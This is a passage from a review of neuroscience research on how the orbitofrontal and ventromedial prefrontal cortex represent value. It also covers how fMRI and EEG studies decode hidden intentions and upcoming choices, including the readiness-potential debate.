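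Perkins and Rich recorded 322 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of two monkeys. A neuron that encodes the integrated value of the chosen option should respond in the same direction to increases in that option's sweetness and probability. About 10 percent of the neurons did so at any given time. Between 20 and 30 percent encoded a single attribute, and almost none encoded both attributes of the rejected option.

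The firing of the single-attribute cells showed no tendency to vary with the other attribute of the same option. This makes it less likely that many of them were value cells whose response to that attribute was too weak to detect. Perkins and Rich also set the statistical thresholds so that chance would produce each pattern equally often, which makes the gap between 10 percent and 20 to 30 percent harder to dismiss.

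Evidence of comparison appeared only when the analysis took account of gaze. About 200 milliseconds after a monkey looked at a bar, neurons' firing tended to increase with the value of that bar and decrease with the value of the matching bar in the other option. Suppose the left drink has sweetness level 4 and the right one has level 2. A neuron with a baseline of 10 spikes per second might add one spike per second for each level of the sweetness bar the monkey is looking at and subtract one for each level of the other. It would fire at 12 spikes per second when the monkey looks at the left bar and at 8 when it looks at the right, whatever the probabilities are. In the recordings, the signs of the average response to the two bars reversed in this way when the monkey moved its eyes.

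These effects were modest. No more than about 10 percent of neurons significantly encoded a particular attribute relative to gaze at any one time, and fewer encoded both of the bars being compared. But neurons that responded more positively to the bar in view tended to respond more negatively to its counterpart, with correlations of −0.47 for sweetness and −0.86 for probability.

### How far the two sets of results conflict

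Perkins and Rich suggest that some signals that earlier studies interpreted as the difference in value between options were comparisons of attributes, which rise and fall with overall value. This is plausible for tasks in which both options vary in the same two attributes. It less easily explains the chosen value cells in the juice-choice task, because comparing volumes would not make two drops of A equivalent to six of B.

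The tasks also encourage different strategies. With juices, the monkey sees flavour and amount in the same symbols and cannot look at one without the other, whereas separate bars let it consider the attributes one at a time. Perkins and Rich accept that choosing between options with no attributes in common might require integrated values, but they see better evidence that such values are compared in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex than in the OFC.

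However, a lack of shared attributes cannot be the whole explanation. In *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves* (Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz, 2019), monkeys chose between bundles of the same two juices in different amounts. An indifference curve connects bundles that a monkey likes equally, such as one with more of the first juice and one with more of the second. The monkeys could have compared the bundles juice by juice, yet some orbitofrontal signals combined both amounts into a single quantity that fitted these curves.

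The order in which information arrives may matter more. Perkins and Rich describe another group's experiment that revealed attributes one by one. Neurons responded to the first two attributes in the same direction when both belonged to one option, as if adding them up, but in opposite directions when they were the same kind of attribute from different options, as in a comparison. If this is right, the OFC can either combine an option's attributes or compare options, depending partly on where the monkey is currently getting its information.

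Attribute comparisons do not remove the need for a common scale either. The monkeys' choices fitted a model that adds weighted sweetness and probability better than one that multiplies them. Write $s$ and $p$ for the two attributes and $w_s$ and $w_p$ for their weights. Then

$$w_s(s_1-s_2)+w_p(p_1-p_2)=(w_s s_1+w_p p_1)-(w_s s_2+w_p p_2).$$

On the left, the monkey compares the options on each attribute and then combines the differences. On the right, it values each option and then compares the totals. Both procedures always favour the same option, so choices alone could not distinguish them. When one drink is sweeter and the other more likely, the left-hand procedure must still weigh sweetness against probability, and the monkeys did take both attributes into account. The recordings are therefore evidence against the idea that the OFC always values whole options before comparing them, but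 the brain may still put different kinds of advantage on one scale, in the OFC or elsewhere.

### The orbitofrontal cortex as a map of the task

Task-state theorists think the OFC holds a map of the task, and they treat value as one part of that map. In Wilson and colleagues' 2014 account, the map includes facts the animal cannot currently see. Suppose that object A brings food and object B does not, and then this reverses. Without a map, the animal has to unlearn the old values and learn new ones, but with one it can treat the two arrangements as different states and switch between them. The map also includes what tends to follow from each state, so the animal can use it to predict the outcome of a choice and how good that outcome would be.

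Barack describes an imaging experiment by Nicolas Schuck and colleagues that tested the idea directly. People saw a face and a house superimposed and judged whether one of them was young or old. When the age changed, they had to switch from judging faces to judging houses, or the reverse. So they had to keep track of the current category, the previous category and their previous response, none of which the picture revealed. Only the medial OFC carried information about all three.

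The task-state account can also explain the rule-selective cells that Wallis and colleagues found in the OFC. Expected reward could not explain their firing, but the rule is part of the state of the task. However, chosen value cells represent two drops of grape juice and six of cranberry alike, even though these are different outcomes. A map that recorded only outcomes would not explain this, so the map has to include value, as task-state theorists generally accept.

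Value theorists have also moved closer to the task-map theory. Satoshi Tsujimoto and colleagues had monkeys look at one of two targets, following an instruction to stay with their previous target or shift to the other. Orbitofrontal activity at the end of a trial depended on which target the monkey had just chosen. Since the targets differed only in position, this looked like a spatial signal, which value theory does not predict. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai reply that the cells may have encoded the identity of the chosen target, much as chosen juice cells encode the identity of a juice, because the monkey needed it for the next trial. That is a reasonable reading, but a task map should also contain a memory of the last target, since it determines the next move. The more value theory relies on such identities, the harder it is to design an experiment that distinguishes the two theories.

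The map account has the opposite weakness of being too broad. Barack points out that the hippocampus and the anterior cingulate cortex also seem to represent task states, so the account may not identify anything special about the OFC. Eric Knudsen and Joni Wallis propose a compromise in which the central OFC sets and updates the values of task states, while other regions may represent the states themselves.

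### Value as an output

Pessiglione and Daunizeau (2021), in *Bridging across functional models*, offer a different way to combine the theories. Most models of choice take the values of the options as inputs and explain how the brain picks the highest. They don't explain where the values come from. Pessiglione and Daunizeau argue that this is the harder problem, because value, unlike colour, is not a feature of the outside world. If the OFC received values ready-made, some other region would already have computed them.

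Their model of the OFC is a two-layer network. Units in the first layer respond to features of an item, such as its healthiness and tastiness or its place in the task, and units in the second combine these features. A neuron outside the OFC can then recover the item's value from a weighted sum of the second layer's activity. This value is a position on a scale, not just a rank, because people can say how much they like a single item without comparing it to anything. Recordings from the network would show features of the task as well as value, which could explain why there is evidence for both theories in the same region.

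In human imaging, orbitofrontal activity rises with value, but in monkeys many single cells fire less as value goes up. The model can produce both patterns. In the simulations, some units become more active as value rises and others less, and total activity can still rise slightly if the increases outweigh the decreases. Pessiglione and Daunizeau selected the versions of the network whose total activity correlated weakly with value (0.05 to 0.1), as in human data. In these versions, between 49.8 and 65.6 percent of units correlated positively with value, compared with 53.8 percent in a set of monkey recordings. The two findings are therefore compatible, but this is not a demanding test of the model, since others with a similar mixture of units might fit as well.

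The network's first layer could explain why many neurons encode only sweetness or only probability, but the network accounts less well for how individual attributes are compared. To model choices between two items, Pessiglione and Daunizeau added feedback connections that let the network represent the overall value of the item in view alongside that of an item processed earlier. In Perkins and Rich's recordings, however, the opposition was mainly between one sweetness and another or one probability and another, so the comparison began before the attributes had been combined into a single value.

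## Brain imaging of value across different kinds of reward

Experimenters who record from neurons usually offer monkeys a choice of juices. People in a brain scanner can choose among snacks, gadgets and gambles, which is a harder test of whether the brain values different rewards in a common currency. But functional MRI (fMRI) cannot separate the activity of neighbouring neurons. Most of the evidence concerns the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC).

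### One area for snacks, goods and gambles

Chib, Rangel and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence for a Common Representation of Decision Values for Dissimilar Goods*, scanned people while they made real purchasing decisions about food, other consumer goods and monetary gambles. In one area of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), activity correlated with the value people placed on items in all three categories. Chib and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain values different kinds of goods in a common currency.

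Single imaging experiments are usually small, and researchers may concentrate on regions where they expect to find something. Meta-analyses pool the locations that many experiments report. In *The root of all value*, Levy and Glimcher (2012) used a meta-analysis to conclude that a part of the vmPFC and orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) is the main area representing value on a common scale. However, they looked only at the vmPFC and its surroundings, so they could not compare this area with the rest of the brain.

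Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, pooled whole-brain results from 206 studies with 3,857 participants. For each point in the brain, they calculated the percentage of studies that reported an effect of value within 10 millimetres. They left out analyses of preselected regions, which would have favoured the regions researchers already had in mind.

Across studies, activity in the vmPFC and the front of the ventral striatum mostly rose with value. In the anterior insula, the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, the thalamus and other parts of the striatum, some studies reported that activity rose with value and others that it fell. Both results appeared more often than expected by chance.

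A region that responds to anything important could produce this mixture. Suppose its response is 5 when someone wins 10 euros, 5 when they lose 10 euros and 1 when nothing happens. Its activity would rise with value in an experiment with only wins and neutral outcomes, but fall with value in one with only losses and neutral outcomes. Bartra and colleagues therefore suggest that these regions signal arousal or salience. Researchers can't distinguish such a signal from a value signal if they use only rewards.

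The vmPFC and ventral striatum responded to money and to primary rewards such as juice. They responded both when people faced a decision and when the outcome arrived. The response before the outcome would be expected if the brain used a common scale of value to make decisions and not only to learn. *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2024) reports that a later meta-analysis by Clithero and Rangel also found signs of a core valuation system.

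These analyses show that studies find peak activity in roughly the same place. Two studies can count toward the same point even when their peaks lie almost 20 millimetres apart, on opposite sides of it. A sphere with a 10-millimetre radius has a volume of about 4 cubic centimetres and can contain many millions of neurons.

### Why overlapping signals may not be a shared code

An overlap between snacks and gadgets could come from shared neurons or from two intermingled groups. An fMRI image consists of *voxels*, blocks of tissue a few millimetres wide. Suppose two neighbouring voxels respond as follows to items that a person values highly:

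| Arrangement | Item | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cells | Snack | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Separate cells | Gadget | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Shared cells | Snack | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Shared cells | Gadget | 7 | 3 | 5 |

The average is 5 in every row, so an analysis of average activity would find the same overlap under both arrangements, but the pattern across voxels differs. With separate cells, subtracting the average leaves (+2, −2) for the snack and (−2, +2) for the gadget, so a decoder trained to recognize valuable snacks would get gadgets backwards. With shared cells, the pattern is (+2, −2) for both, so the decoder would work on gadgets too.

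Daniel McNamee, Antonio Rangel and John O'Doherty ran a test of this kind in 2013. Thirteen people bid up to 4 euros for an 80 percent chance of receiving a snack, a consumer good or a sum of money. The researchers first removed the ordinary value signal from each voxel, then trained decoders to separate high-value from low-value items in one category and tested them on another. In a medial prefrontal area above the orbital surface, the decoders worked for all six combinations of training and test category.

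Lower down, in the medial OFC, decoders of value worked only within a category. The code for food was further back and the code for consumer goods further forward, and money had no code of its own. The brain may need both category-specific codes and a common one. To work out what salted peanuts are worth to someone who is thirsty, it has to take account of their saltiness before it can compare them with a book.

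Both findings have weaknesses. People bid zero by not pressing a button, so a decoder could have detected the button press instead of the value. When the researchers left out the zero bids, the shared code appeared only at a more lenient statistical threshold. But it also appeared in the data from the 2009 experiment, in which people pressed a button on every trial. The evidence for category-specific codes depends partly on a decoder's failure to work across categories, which may only mean that the shared information was too weak to detect.

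Shuster and Levy (2018), in *Common Sense in Choice*, asked whether the code also carries over between the senses. They scanned 26 people choosing between a certain 10 shekels and a lottery, whose terms appeared as text or came through headphones. They calculated a lottery's subjective value as

$$SV = p \times A^{\alpha},$$

where $p$ is the chance of winning, $A$ is the amount and $\alpha$ is the person's attitude to risk. A 45 percent chance of 45 shekels is worth 20.25 to someone with an $\alpha$ of 1, who takes it over the certain 10. With an $\alpha$ of 0.5 it is worth 3.02, less than the 3.16 for the certain amount, so that person declines.

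In one imaging study, activity in the front of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) tracked the subjective value of a lottery whether people saw or heard it, and a decoder trained on one kind of trial could read value from the other. Visual and auditory areas also carried value signals, but only for lotteries presented in their own sense. This is good evidence that the vmPFC code does not depend on how the information arrives. It is weaker evidence about whether the code is shared across different kinds of reward, because the reward was always money.

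Even if a decoder trained on one kind of reward works on another, the same neurons may not be involved. In the example above, separate snack cells and gadget cells would produce the same pattern if both types were more common in voxel 1. Ruling this out requires recordings from single neurons. The clearest cases of neurons that encode value across rewards are so far the orbitofrontal cells that encode chosen value, which have mostly been tested with juices.

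Choice also may not depend on the signal. Attractive items may please people, and easy decisions may make them confident, so activity related to either feeling would follow value without helping to select anything. The signal's direction is not a reliable guide to its role. Papageorgiou, Sallet and colleagues (2017), in *Inverted activity patterns in ventromedial prefrontal cortex during value-guided decision-making*, found that vmPFC activity in macaques reflected the value of choices, as in people, but in the opposite direction.

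### Choosing the worst item

In nearly all of these experiments, people tried to get what they liked best, so the most rewarding item was also the one that best fitted their goal. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019) separated reward from fit with the goal in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*. Thirty people rated products from 0 to 10 and then saw them in sets of four inside a scanner. They picked the best item in each set in one block of trials and the worst in the other.

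Take a set with ratings of 9, 6, 6 and 3. *Relative* value is the value of the chosen item minus the average of the others, and *overall* value is the average of the whole set. *Goal value* is how well an item fits the instruction. For choosing the worst, we can write it as 10 minus the rating:

| Instruction | Rating of chosen item | Relative reward value | Relative goal value | Overall reward value | Overall goal value |
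|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best | 9 | +4 | +4 | 6 | 6 |
| Choose the worst | 3 | −4 | +4 | 6 | 4 |

Frömer and colleagues examined the vmPFC and ventral striatum, using the map from Bartra's meta-analysis. Activity there rose with relative goal value and was unrelated to relative reward value. Picking a clearly bad item when told to choose the worst thus had the same kind of effect as picking a clearly good one when told to choose the best. A whole-brain search found no region that tracked relative reward value, even at a lenient threshold.

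This reversal suggests that the comparison signal depends on what the person is trying to do. A brain with one fixed scale of reward could do both tasks without this reversal, by looking for the highest reward in one and the lowest in the other.

Response times changed in the same way. People chose the best item faster when the whole set was attractive, a speedup that researchers had often attributed to the energizing effect of reward. But people took longer to choose the worst item from an attractive set. Frömer and colleagues reproduced both patterns with a model in which the items race to a threshold and inhibit one another, as long as each item's input was its goal value rather than its reward value.

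However, activity in the network also tracked overall reward value, as did people's ratings of how much they liked a set, whichever instruction they were given. Frömer and colleagues suggest that the brain automatically appraises the options while choosing among them. On this account, activity in the vmPFC and striatum still reflects reward, but reward plays no direct part in the comparison.

The goal signal could itself be a by-product, because a large relative goal value makes a decision easy. Frömer and colleagues accept that the activity might reflect confidence or the good feeling that comes with it. The effects were also small. Adding all the measures of value to the statistical model raised the share of trial-to-trial variation it explained from 6.2 to 6.9 percent, though single-trial fMRI data are very noisy. The choices in the scanner were hypothetical, but response times followed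 the same pattern in a separate experiment where people could receive a product.

The juice-choice recordings have the same ambiguity. The monkeys always worked for the juice they preferred and never had to pick the one they liked least, so a chosen value cell could be responding to how well an offer fits the goal of getting the preferred juice.

### A chair as firewood or as an anchor

Castegnetti, Zurita and De Martino (2021), in *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior*, changed the goal more thoroughly. Thirty people imagined that they had crash-landed on a desert island with a cargo of 120 everyday items. They could light a fire to attract rescuers, or anchor a small boat until morning and then leave in it. A wooden chair would be useful as firewood, and a safe would be useful as an anchor. Before the scan, participants rated every item's usefulness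 for each goal and estimated its price. The usefulness ratings for the two goals had a correlation of only 0.12, and price was nearly unrelated to both.

In the scanner, people sometimes chose which of two items would better serve the current goal. As with the worst item, activity in the vmPFC tracked fit with that goal, following the difference between the two items' usefulness for it. Activity did not follow price or usefulness for the other goal, even at a lenient statistical threshold.

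The lack of a price signal need not contradict Frömer's finding that overall reward value persists, because price is a poor measure of reward here. Participants were not going to receive the items, and people don't always like expensive things. Castegnetti and colleagues did not measure how much participants wanted each item for its own sake.

On most trials, people only imagined using a single item. On those trials, average vmPFC activity no longer tracked usefulness, but the pattern of activity across voxels did, with items of similar usefulness producing similar patterns. Items of similar usefulness also produced similar patterns in the OFC, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, parts of the visual cortex, and the hippocampus.

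Castegnetti and colleagues then trained decoders to separate more useful from less useful items under one goal and tested them under both. Guessing would score 50 percent:

| Region | Tested on the same goal | Tested on the other goal |
|---|---|---|
| vmPFC | 51.8% | 52.0% |
| OFC | 52.4% | 51.1% |
| Dorsolateral PFC | 54.3% | 50.0% |

They conclude that the vmPFC represents how useful an item is for the current goal, in a code that stays the same across goals. A chair's usefulness changes with the plan, but the pattern for "very useful" looks the same under either plan. This would be the kind of shared format that the cross-condition test is meant to detect, but for value instead of a rule.

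The evidence for it is weak. The accuracy of 52 percent is only two percentage points above chance, although prefrontal decoding often does little better. The apparent difference between regions is also uncertain, because the loss of accuracy across goals did not differ significantly between regions when tested directly. Vividness could also be a confound, since useful items may be easier to imagine vividly. Castegnetti and colleagues told people to imagine every item as vividly as possible, but could not control whether they did.

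Both goals were also ways off the island, so a code for "this will help me escape" would apply to both without being a common currency for unrelated goals. Each choice involved only one goal, so participants never needed a common scale to choose between a good piece of firewood and a good anchor.

### What researchers mean by a value signal

The common currency remains a standard idea in the field. In *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) write that neuroeconomics treats subjective value as a common neural currency for comparing unlike options. Sripada (2026) defends the idea more cautiously, and Barack's 2025 account of the orbitofrontal cortex presents value theory alongside a leading rival.

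Researchers use "subjective value" for several quantities, which is part of the difficulty. Zheng and colleagues distinguish the worth of an outcome, the worth of an option once its probabilities are included, and the difference in worth between two options. They point out that the last two are equal when the alternative is worth zero. Shuster and Levy's task has a similar limitation because the alternative was always 10 shekels, so for any one person a lottery's value and its advantage over the alternative rose and fell together.

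Frömer's relative value, which is a difference between options, changed with the goal. This is evidence against treating vmPFC activity during choice as a fixed measure of how rewarding the chosen item is. The brain could still represent a stable value for each item at an earlier stage and then convert it into fit with the goal.

People may also differ in whether they compare whole options or compare them attribute by attribute. Le Houcq Corbi and Soutschek (2024), in *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions*, found that activity in the striatum matched whichever strategy best explained a person's choices. A drug that blocks dopamine made people rely less on their dominant strategy. Averaging over many participants could therefore appear to show a single value signal when individuals are computing different things.

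These findings do not show where the brain represents the goal. Some part of the brain must keep track of the instruction, because the same item can be a good choice in one block and a bad one in the next. Frömer and colleagues tested the two instructions in separate blocks and adjusted for each block's average activity, so their analysis could not have detected a region whose signal for the current goal stays constant throughout a block.

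## Decoding hidden intentions and upcoming choices from human brain activity

Frömer's participants followed one instruction for a whole block. In other experiments, people chose a new goal on every trial and kept it secret until they acted. During the wait, the experimenters used a decoder to try to identify the goal.

### Adding or subtracting in secret

Haynes, Sakai and colleagues (2007), in *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain*, scanned eight people with functional MRI (fMRI) while they did simple arithmetic. Each trial had four steps:

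1. The word "select" appeared, and the person silently chose to add or to subtract.
2. The person held this intention in mind for between 2.7 and 10.8 seconds.
3. Two numbers appeared, such as 47 and 25, and the person did the chosen calculation.
4. Two seconds later, four possible answers appeared. One was the correct sum (72), one was the correct difference (22), and two were wrong. The person pressed a button to pick an answer, which revealed the choice.

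People picked a wrong answer only about 5 percent of the time, so they were doing the calculations and not guessing. The answers appeared in random positions, so nobody could prepare a particular button press during the delay.

Haynes and colleagues trained decoders on small spheres of voxels throughout the prefrontal cortex (PFC). During the delay, accuracy was highest in the front part of the medial PFC, where it reached 71 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy was also above chance in several lateral prefrontal areas. Average activity in the medial area was the same for both intentions, which suggests that the decoder was not just detecting that one calculation was harder to prepare.

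Once the numbers appeared, accuracy in the front medial area fell to chance. An area higher up and further back, which had carried no detectable information during the delay, now distinguished addition from subtraction. Haynes and colleagues concluded that the front area encodes a goal while a person prepares and the rear area encodes it while they carry it out. But people were calculating by then, so the rear area might reflect the arithmetic rather than the intention to do it. The experiment also could not separate the intention to add from the rule for turning two numbers into an answer.

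The decoder's 71 percent accuracy applies to patterns that each summarized about 16 trials, not to individual thoughts. Each person completed eight runs of 32 trials. For each run, the researchers estimated one pattern for all the addition trials and one for all the subtraction trials, which removed much of the noise in a single trial. They then trained the decoder on seven runs and tested it on the eighth. Each person therefore supplied 16 test patterns, and the decoder classified 11 or 12 of them correctly on average. The researchers also searched many positions and reported the best one, so the same position would probably do somewhat worse in a new group of people.

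### Predicting a choice before people report making it

The trials in the arithmetic experiment followed each other too quickly for the researchers to examine the time before people decided. A slower experiment in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) made this possible. People pressed a left or right button whenever they felt the urge. A new letter appeared on the screen every half second, and they remembered which letter was showing when they became aware of their decision. They reported making 88.6 percent of their decisions within the last second before the press.

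The researchers could predict which button a person would press from activity in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, 7 seconds before the reported decision. Since the fMRI signal lags behind neural activity, the activity itself could have come up to 10 seconds before the decision. An area around the precuneus, on the inner surface of the parietal lobe, was also predictive. Accuracy reached about 60 percent. The researchers could also predict when the person would press the button, up to 5 seconds ahead, from activity in other areas, mainly the supplementary motor area (SMA), which helps prepare movements.

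Soon and colleagues concluded that a network of control areas starts to prepare a decision long before the person is aware of it. The decoding accuracy is low for such a strong conclusion. On the measure of sensitivity that Pohl and colleagues use, a decoder that is right 60 percent of the time, and equally accurate for both choices, removes only about 3 percent of the uncertainty about the choice. The accuracy alone cannot establish whether the brain had already decided and fMRI measured the decision poorly, or whether the brain had only a slight leaning that could still change.

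Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, repeated the experiment with a stronger scanner and voxels one millimetre wide. They analysed data from 11 people and scanned only the frontopolar cortex. They could decode the choice from about 7.5 seconds before the reported decision, and accuracy reached 57 percent just before it. Successive activity patterns also became more alike as the decision approached, which the researchers compare to a gradual drift toward a final choice.

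This supports the claim that some information is present early, but it is not a fully independent replication, because Chun Siong Soon and John-Dylan Haynes worked on both experiments. The most informative area was in the left hemisphere this time, whereas the lateral frontopolar area in the first experiment was in the right. The patterns that distinguished left from right presses differed from person to person, so a decoder trained on one brain would probably not work on another.

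### Predicting a choice from the previous one

People are bad at choosing at random. Someone who has just pressed the left button tends to press the right one next, so an observer can predict the next press without a scanner. Lages and Jaworska (2012), in *How Predictable are "Spontaneous Decisions" and "Hidden Intentions"?*, repeated both tasks without recording brain activity and trained a classifier on nothing but the previous response. Allefeld, Soon and colleagues (2013), in *Sequential dependencies between trials in free choice tasks*, later did much the same with the original choices from the 2008 experiment. The results were close to those from the brain:

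| Choice | Accuracy from brain activity | Accuracy from the previous choice |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right button | About 60% in 2008, up to 57% in 2011 | 64% in the 2008 participants; 61.6% in a new group of 12 |
| Add or subtract | 71% in 2007 | 64.1% in a new group of 11 |

The 12 new participants had passed the same test for balanced choices that the 2008 researchers used to select theirs. When Lages and Jaworska included nearly everyone they had tested, accuracy for the button task fell to 55.4 percent, which was not significantly better than chance.

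The original researchers had checked for randomness by counting how often people repeated a choice once, twice and so on. The counts roughly matched those from tossing a coin, but such a check can miss a pattern that helps predict choices. In the 2008 data, people switched buttons on 64.7 percent of trials, so an observer who always guessed "switch" would be right nearly two times in three. Yet if that were the only regularity, the sequence would look almost random, with 0.94 bits of uncertainty per choice compared with 1 bit for a fair coin.

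The similarity between the two columns of accuracies doesn't show that the decoders were using the previous choice. Allefeld and colleagues point out that the accuracies are not directly comparable, because the brain decoders worked on patterns averaged over a run and the behavioural classifiers on single choices. Lages and Jaworska accept that their results are not enough to dismiss the original findings. A trace of the last button press should fade with time, whereas the decoders became more accurate as the next press approached. But Lages and Jaworska suspect that the decoders may have picked up activity left over from the previous trial, particularly when that trial had ended recently.

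The original group tested this directly in *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices* (Soon, Allefeld and colleagues, 2014). Suppose people switch on 64 percent of trials and the brain retains a trace of the previous press. Then 64 percent of the trials that lead to a left press would carry a "right" trace and 36 percent a "left" trace, with the opposite mixture for trials that lead to a right press. Averaging each set would cancel most of the trace, so the two averages would differ by only 28 percent of the full difference between a "left" trace and a "right" one. Sorting the same trials by the *previous* press would recover the full difference. A decoder that relied on such traces should therefore identify the previous choice much better than the next one.

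The researchers sorted the trials by previous choice and by upcoming choice. They could not decode the previous choice, and accuracy was significantly higher for the upcoming one. This is good evidence against the idea that the decoders were reading a lingering trace of the last press.

It also counts against Lages and Jaworska's subtler suggestion that the decoders detected an intention to switch or stay. Such an intention could predict the button in someone who favours one side, since a person who mostly presses right will usually be staying when they press right and switching when they press left. But in any sequence, the numbers of left-to-right and right-to-left switches differ by at most one, so a signal for switching could be used to decode the previous press about as well as the next. However, the test went back only one trial, and Allefeld and colleagues found that most people's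 choices depended on the last two.

### The readiness potential

The idea that the brain decides before the person knows it predates fMRI decoding. It comes largely from the *readiness potential*, a slow negative shift in electrical activity over the middle of the frontal lobes. Electroencephalography (EEG) can detect this shift from about 2 seconds before a voluntary movement. Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked people to watch a clock and note when they felt the urge to flex a wrist. According to *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, people reported the urge about 200 milliseconds before the movement, but the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before it. Libet concluded that the brain starts such actions unconsciously.

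Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2012. In their model, activity $x$ drifts up and down at random, and a movement begins when it reaches a threshold. In each short time step $\Delta t$, it changes by

$$\Delta x = (I - kx)\,\Delta t + c\,\xi\sqrt{\Delta t},$$

where $I$ is a constant push upwards, $k$ is a leak that pulls high activity back down, $\xi$ is a fresh random number and $c$ sets the size of the noise. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, use $I = 0.11$, $k = 0.5$, $c = 0.1$ and a threshold of 0.298. Without noise, activity would settle at $I/k = 0.22$ and the person would never move. The noise makes it fluctuate around that level with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so sooner or later it crosses the threshold.

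To measure the readiness potential, researchers line up many trials at the moment of movement and average them. In the model, activity reaches the threshold at that moment in every trial, so it has usually been rising just beforehand. The average therefore slopes upward (downward in an EEG, because the potential is negative) even though no event in any single trial started the slope. The final rise triggers the movement, but the beginning of the averaged slope does not mark an unconscious decision.

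Other models can produce the same shape, such as one in which the signal climbs steadily from the start of each trial, with a steepness that varies between trials. Recordings from inside the human brain do not show which model is right either. Itzhak Fried and colleagues reported in 2011 that single neurons in the medial frontal lobe gradually increased or decreased their firing before people chose to move. But Gavenas and colleagues note that a network of simulated neurons driven by accumulating noise can reproduce similar activity.

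A slow fluctuation could also explain the early signals in the button-press experiments. If activity in the frontopolar cortex happens to favour the left button slightly, and this bias lasts for several seconds, a decoder could beat chance long before the brain has settled on a choice. The readiness potential mainly concerns *when* someone will move, so evidence about its cause cannot show whether a slow bias explains the early signals about which button they will press.

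Gavenas and colleagues tested whether the readiness potential reflects awareness of an intention. Participants waited for about 3 seconds and then pressed a key whenever they liked. On some trials a tone sounded first, and they had to hold still and say whether they had been preparing to press. Among the 20 people in the EEG analysis, the readiness potential before the tone did not differ between "yes" and "no" answers. The data favoured no difference over a difference by about 11 to 1.

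The potential was larger when the tone came too late for people to stop themselves. Adding these trials to the "yes" answers made the potential appear linked to awareness, which could explain why earlier experiments had found a link. In simulations, the results fitted a model in which people judge whether they were preparing by how their brain activity changes just *after* the tone. This model is plausible, but the researchers chose it because it fitted these data, so it needs a separate test.

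*Action fluency and conscious intention* (Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard, 2026) found the opposite with a more natural task, in which people typed as many words as they could from a category, such as animals. Between words, they sometimes heard a tone and were asked whether they were about to type the next one. When they answered "yes", activity resembling the readiness potential had been stronger before the tone. The researchers estimate that people became aware of their intention more than a second before they would have started typing.

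The two results may be compatible. Deciding when to press a key gives people little to be aware of, whereas someone looking for another animal can tell whether they have found one. Tones that led to a "yes" also came, on average, closer to the expected start of typing. Some of the difference in brain activity could therefore reflect how soon people would type rather than whether they were aware that they were about to.

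### Why a failure to decode is weak evidence

Several conclusions in this area depend on a decoder's failure at particular places or times. One is Haynes's division between front and rear areas, which requires the front area to lose the intention once the calculation starts. But prefrontal information is hard to decode even when it is present. *Just above Chance* (2018), a meta-analysis of published decoding results by Apoorva Bhandari, Christopher Gagne and David Badre, estimated a typical accuracy of 55.4 percent for the prefrontal cortex, where guessing would score 50 percent. The figures for visual areas in the occipital and temporal lobes were 66.6 and 71.0 percent, respectively.

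The arrangement of neurons could explain much of this gap. Suppose a voxel contains a million neurons, and each is randomly assigned to fire more for addition or more for subtraction, always by the same amount. The two groups will be almost equal in size, so the difference between intentions in the voxel's average response will typically be only about 0.1 percent of the difference in a single neuron's response. In visual areas, neighbouring neurons often have similar preferences, so less of the signal cancels out. In the monkeys that learned the match and nonmatch rules, the same electrode often picked up prefrontal neurons favouring opposite rules, which suggests that cancellation is a problem in prefrontal cortex.

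Small samples also make real signals easier to miss. Haynes's eight participants supplied 128 test patterns. If we treat these as independent, a region would need an accuracy of about 57 percent to be significantly better than chance, even without a correction for searching many places. A region with the typical prefrontal accuracy of 55.4 percent would be missed more often than found. The front medial area could therefore have held the intention throughout the calculation, perhaps in a format that was harder to decode.

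### Intentions that nobody has listed

A decoder trained on addition and subtraction combines the activity of the voxels into a score and outputs "add" or "subtract" depending on which side of a cut-off the score falls. It would still output one of the two if a person planned to multiply the numbers or had no plan at all. A decoder could be designed to give no output when a pattern looked unlike both, but this would not reveal what the person intended. The problem hardly arose in Haynes's experiment, because people had agreed to either add or subtract and their answers confirmed that they did so.

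A longer list of options would help only up to a point, because the researchers would need labelled examples of every option, probably from every person, given how much Bode's participants differed. The typing task is closer to everyday life in this respect, since people could intend to type any word that fitted the category. Huang and colleagues learned which word by asking. The most specific information in the EEG was a weak sign of which hand would type the first letter, and it appeared only in averages over many trials and people. Identifying one of 1,000 equally likely words would take about 10 bits of information, whereas the best result in the arithmetic task, 71 percent accuracy between two equally likely options, provides about 0.13 bits.

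A decoder could go beyond its training examples if the brain used a shared format for intentions. For example, if "add" and "subtract" differed in the same way whether a person was working with numbers or with sums of money, a decoder trained on one could decode the other. The cross-condition test described earlier checks for this. But the decoder would still be limited to distinctions that someone had labelled, so it could not detect an unlabelled intention such as hoping to finish early.

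Haynes and colleagues found that prefrontal activity differed between two intentions they had specified in advance, but they acknowledge that this result may be specific to tasks like addition and subtraction. The difference would appear if the medial PFC stored goals in general, but also if it only used different patterns for two kinds of arithmetic.

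## Lesions, inactivation and electrical stimulation

If prefrontal activity differs between two intentions, the difference might control what a person does next or merely accompany it. Experimenters can test which by destroying tissue (a *lesion*), silencing it temporarily (*inactivation*) or driving it with an electric current (*stimulation*). If they silence an area on a random half of trials and choices differ on those trials, the silencing must have changed the choices. A correlation can't establish causation, because something else, such as attention, could produce both the brain signal and the choice. An intervention can show that behaviour depended on the tissue, but not what the tissue represented or in what format.

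### Knowing a rule and failing to follow it

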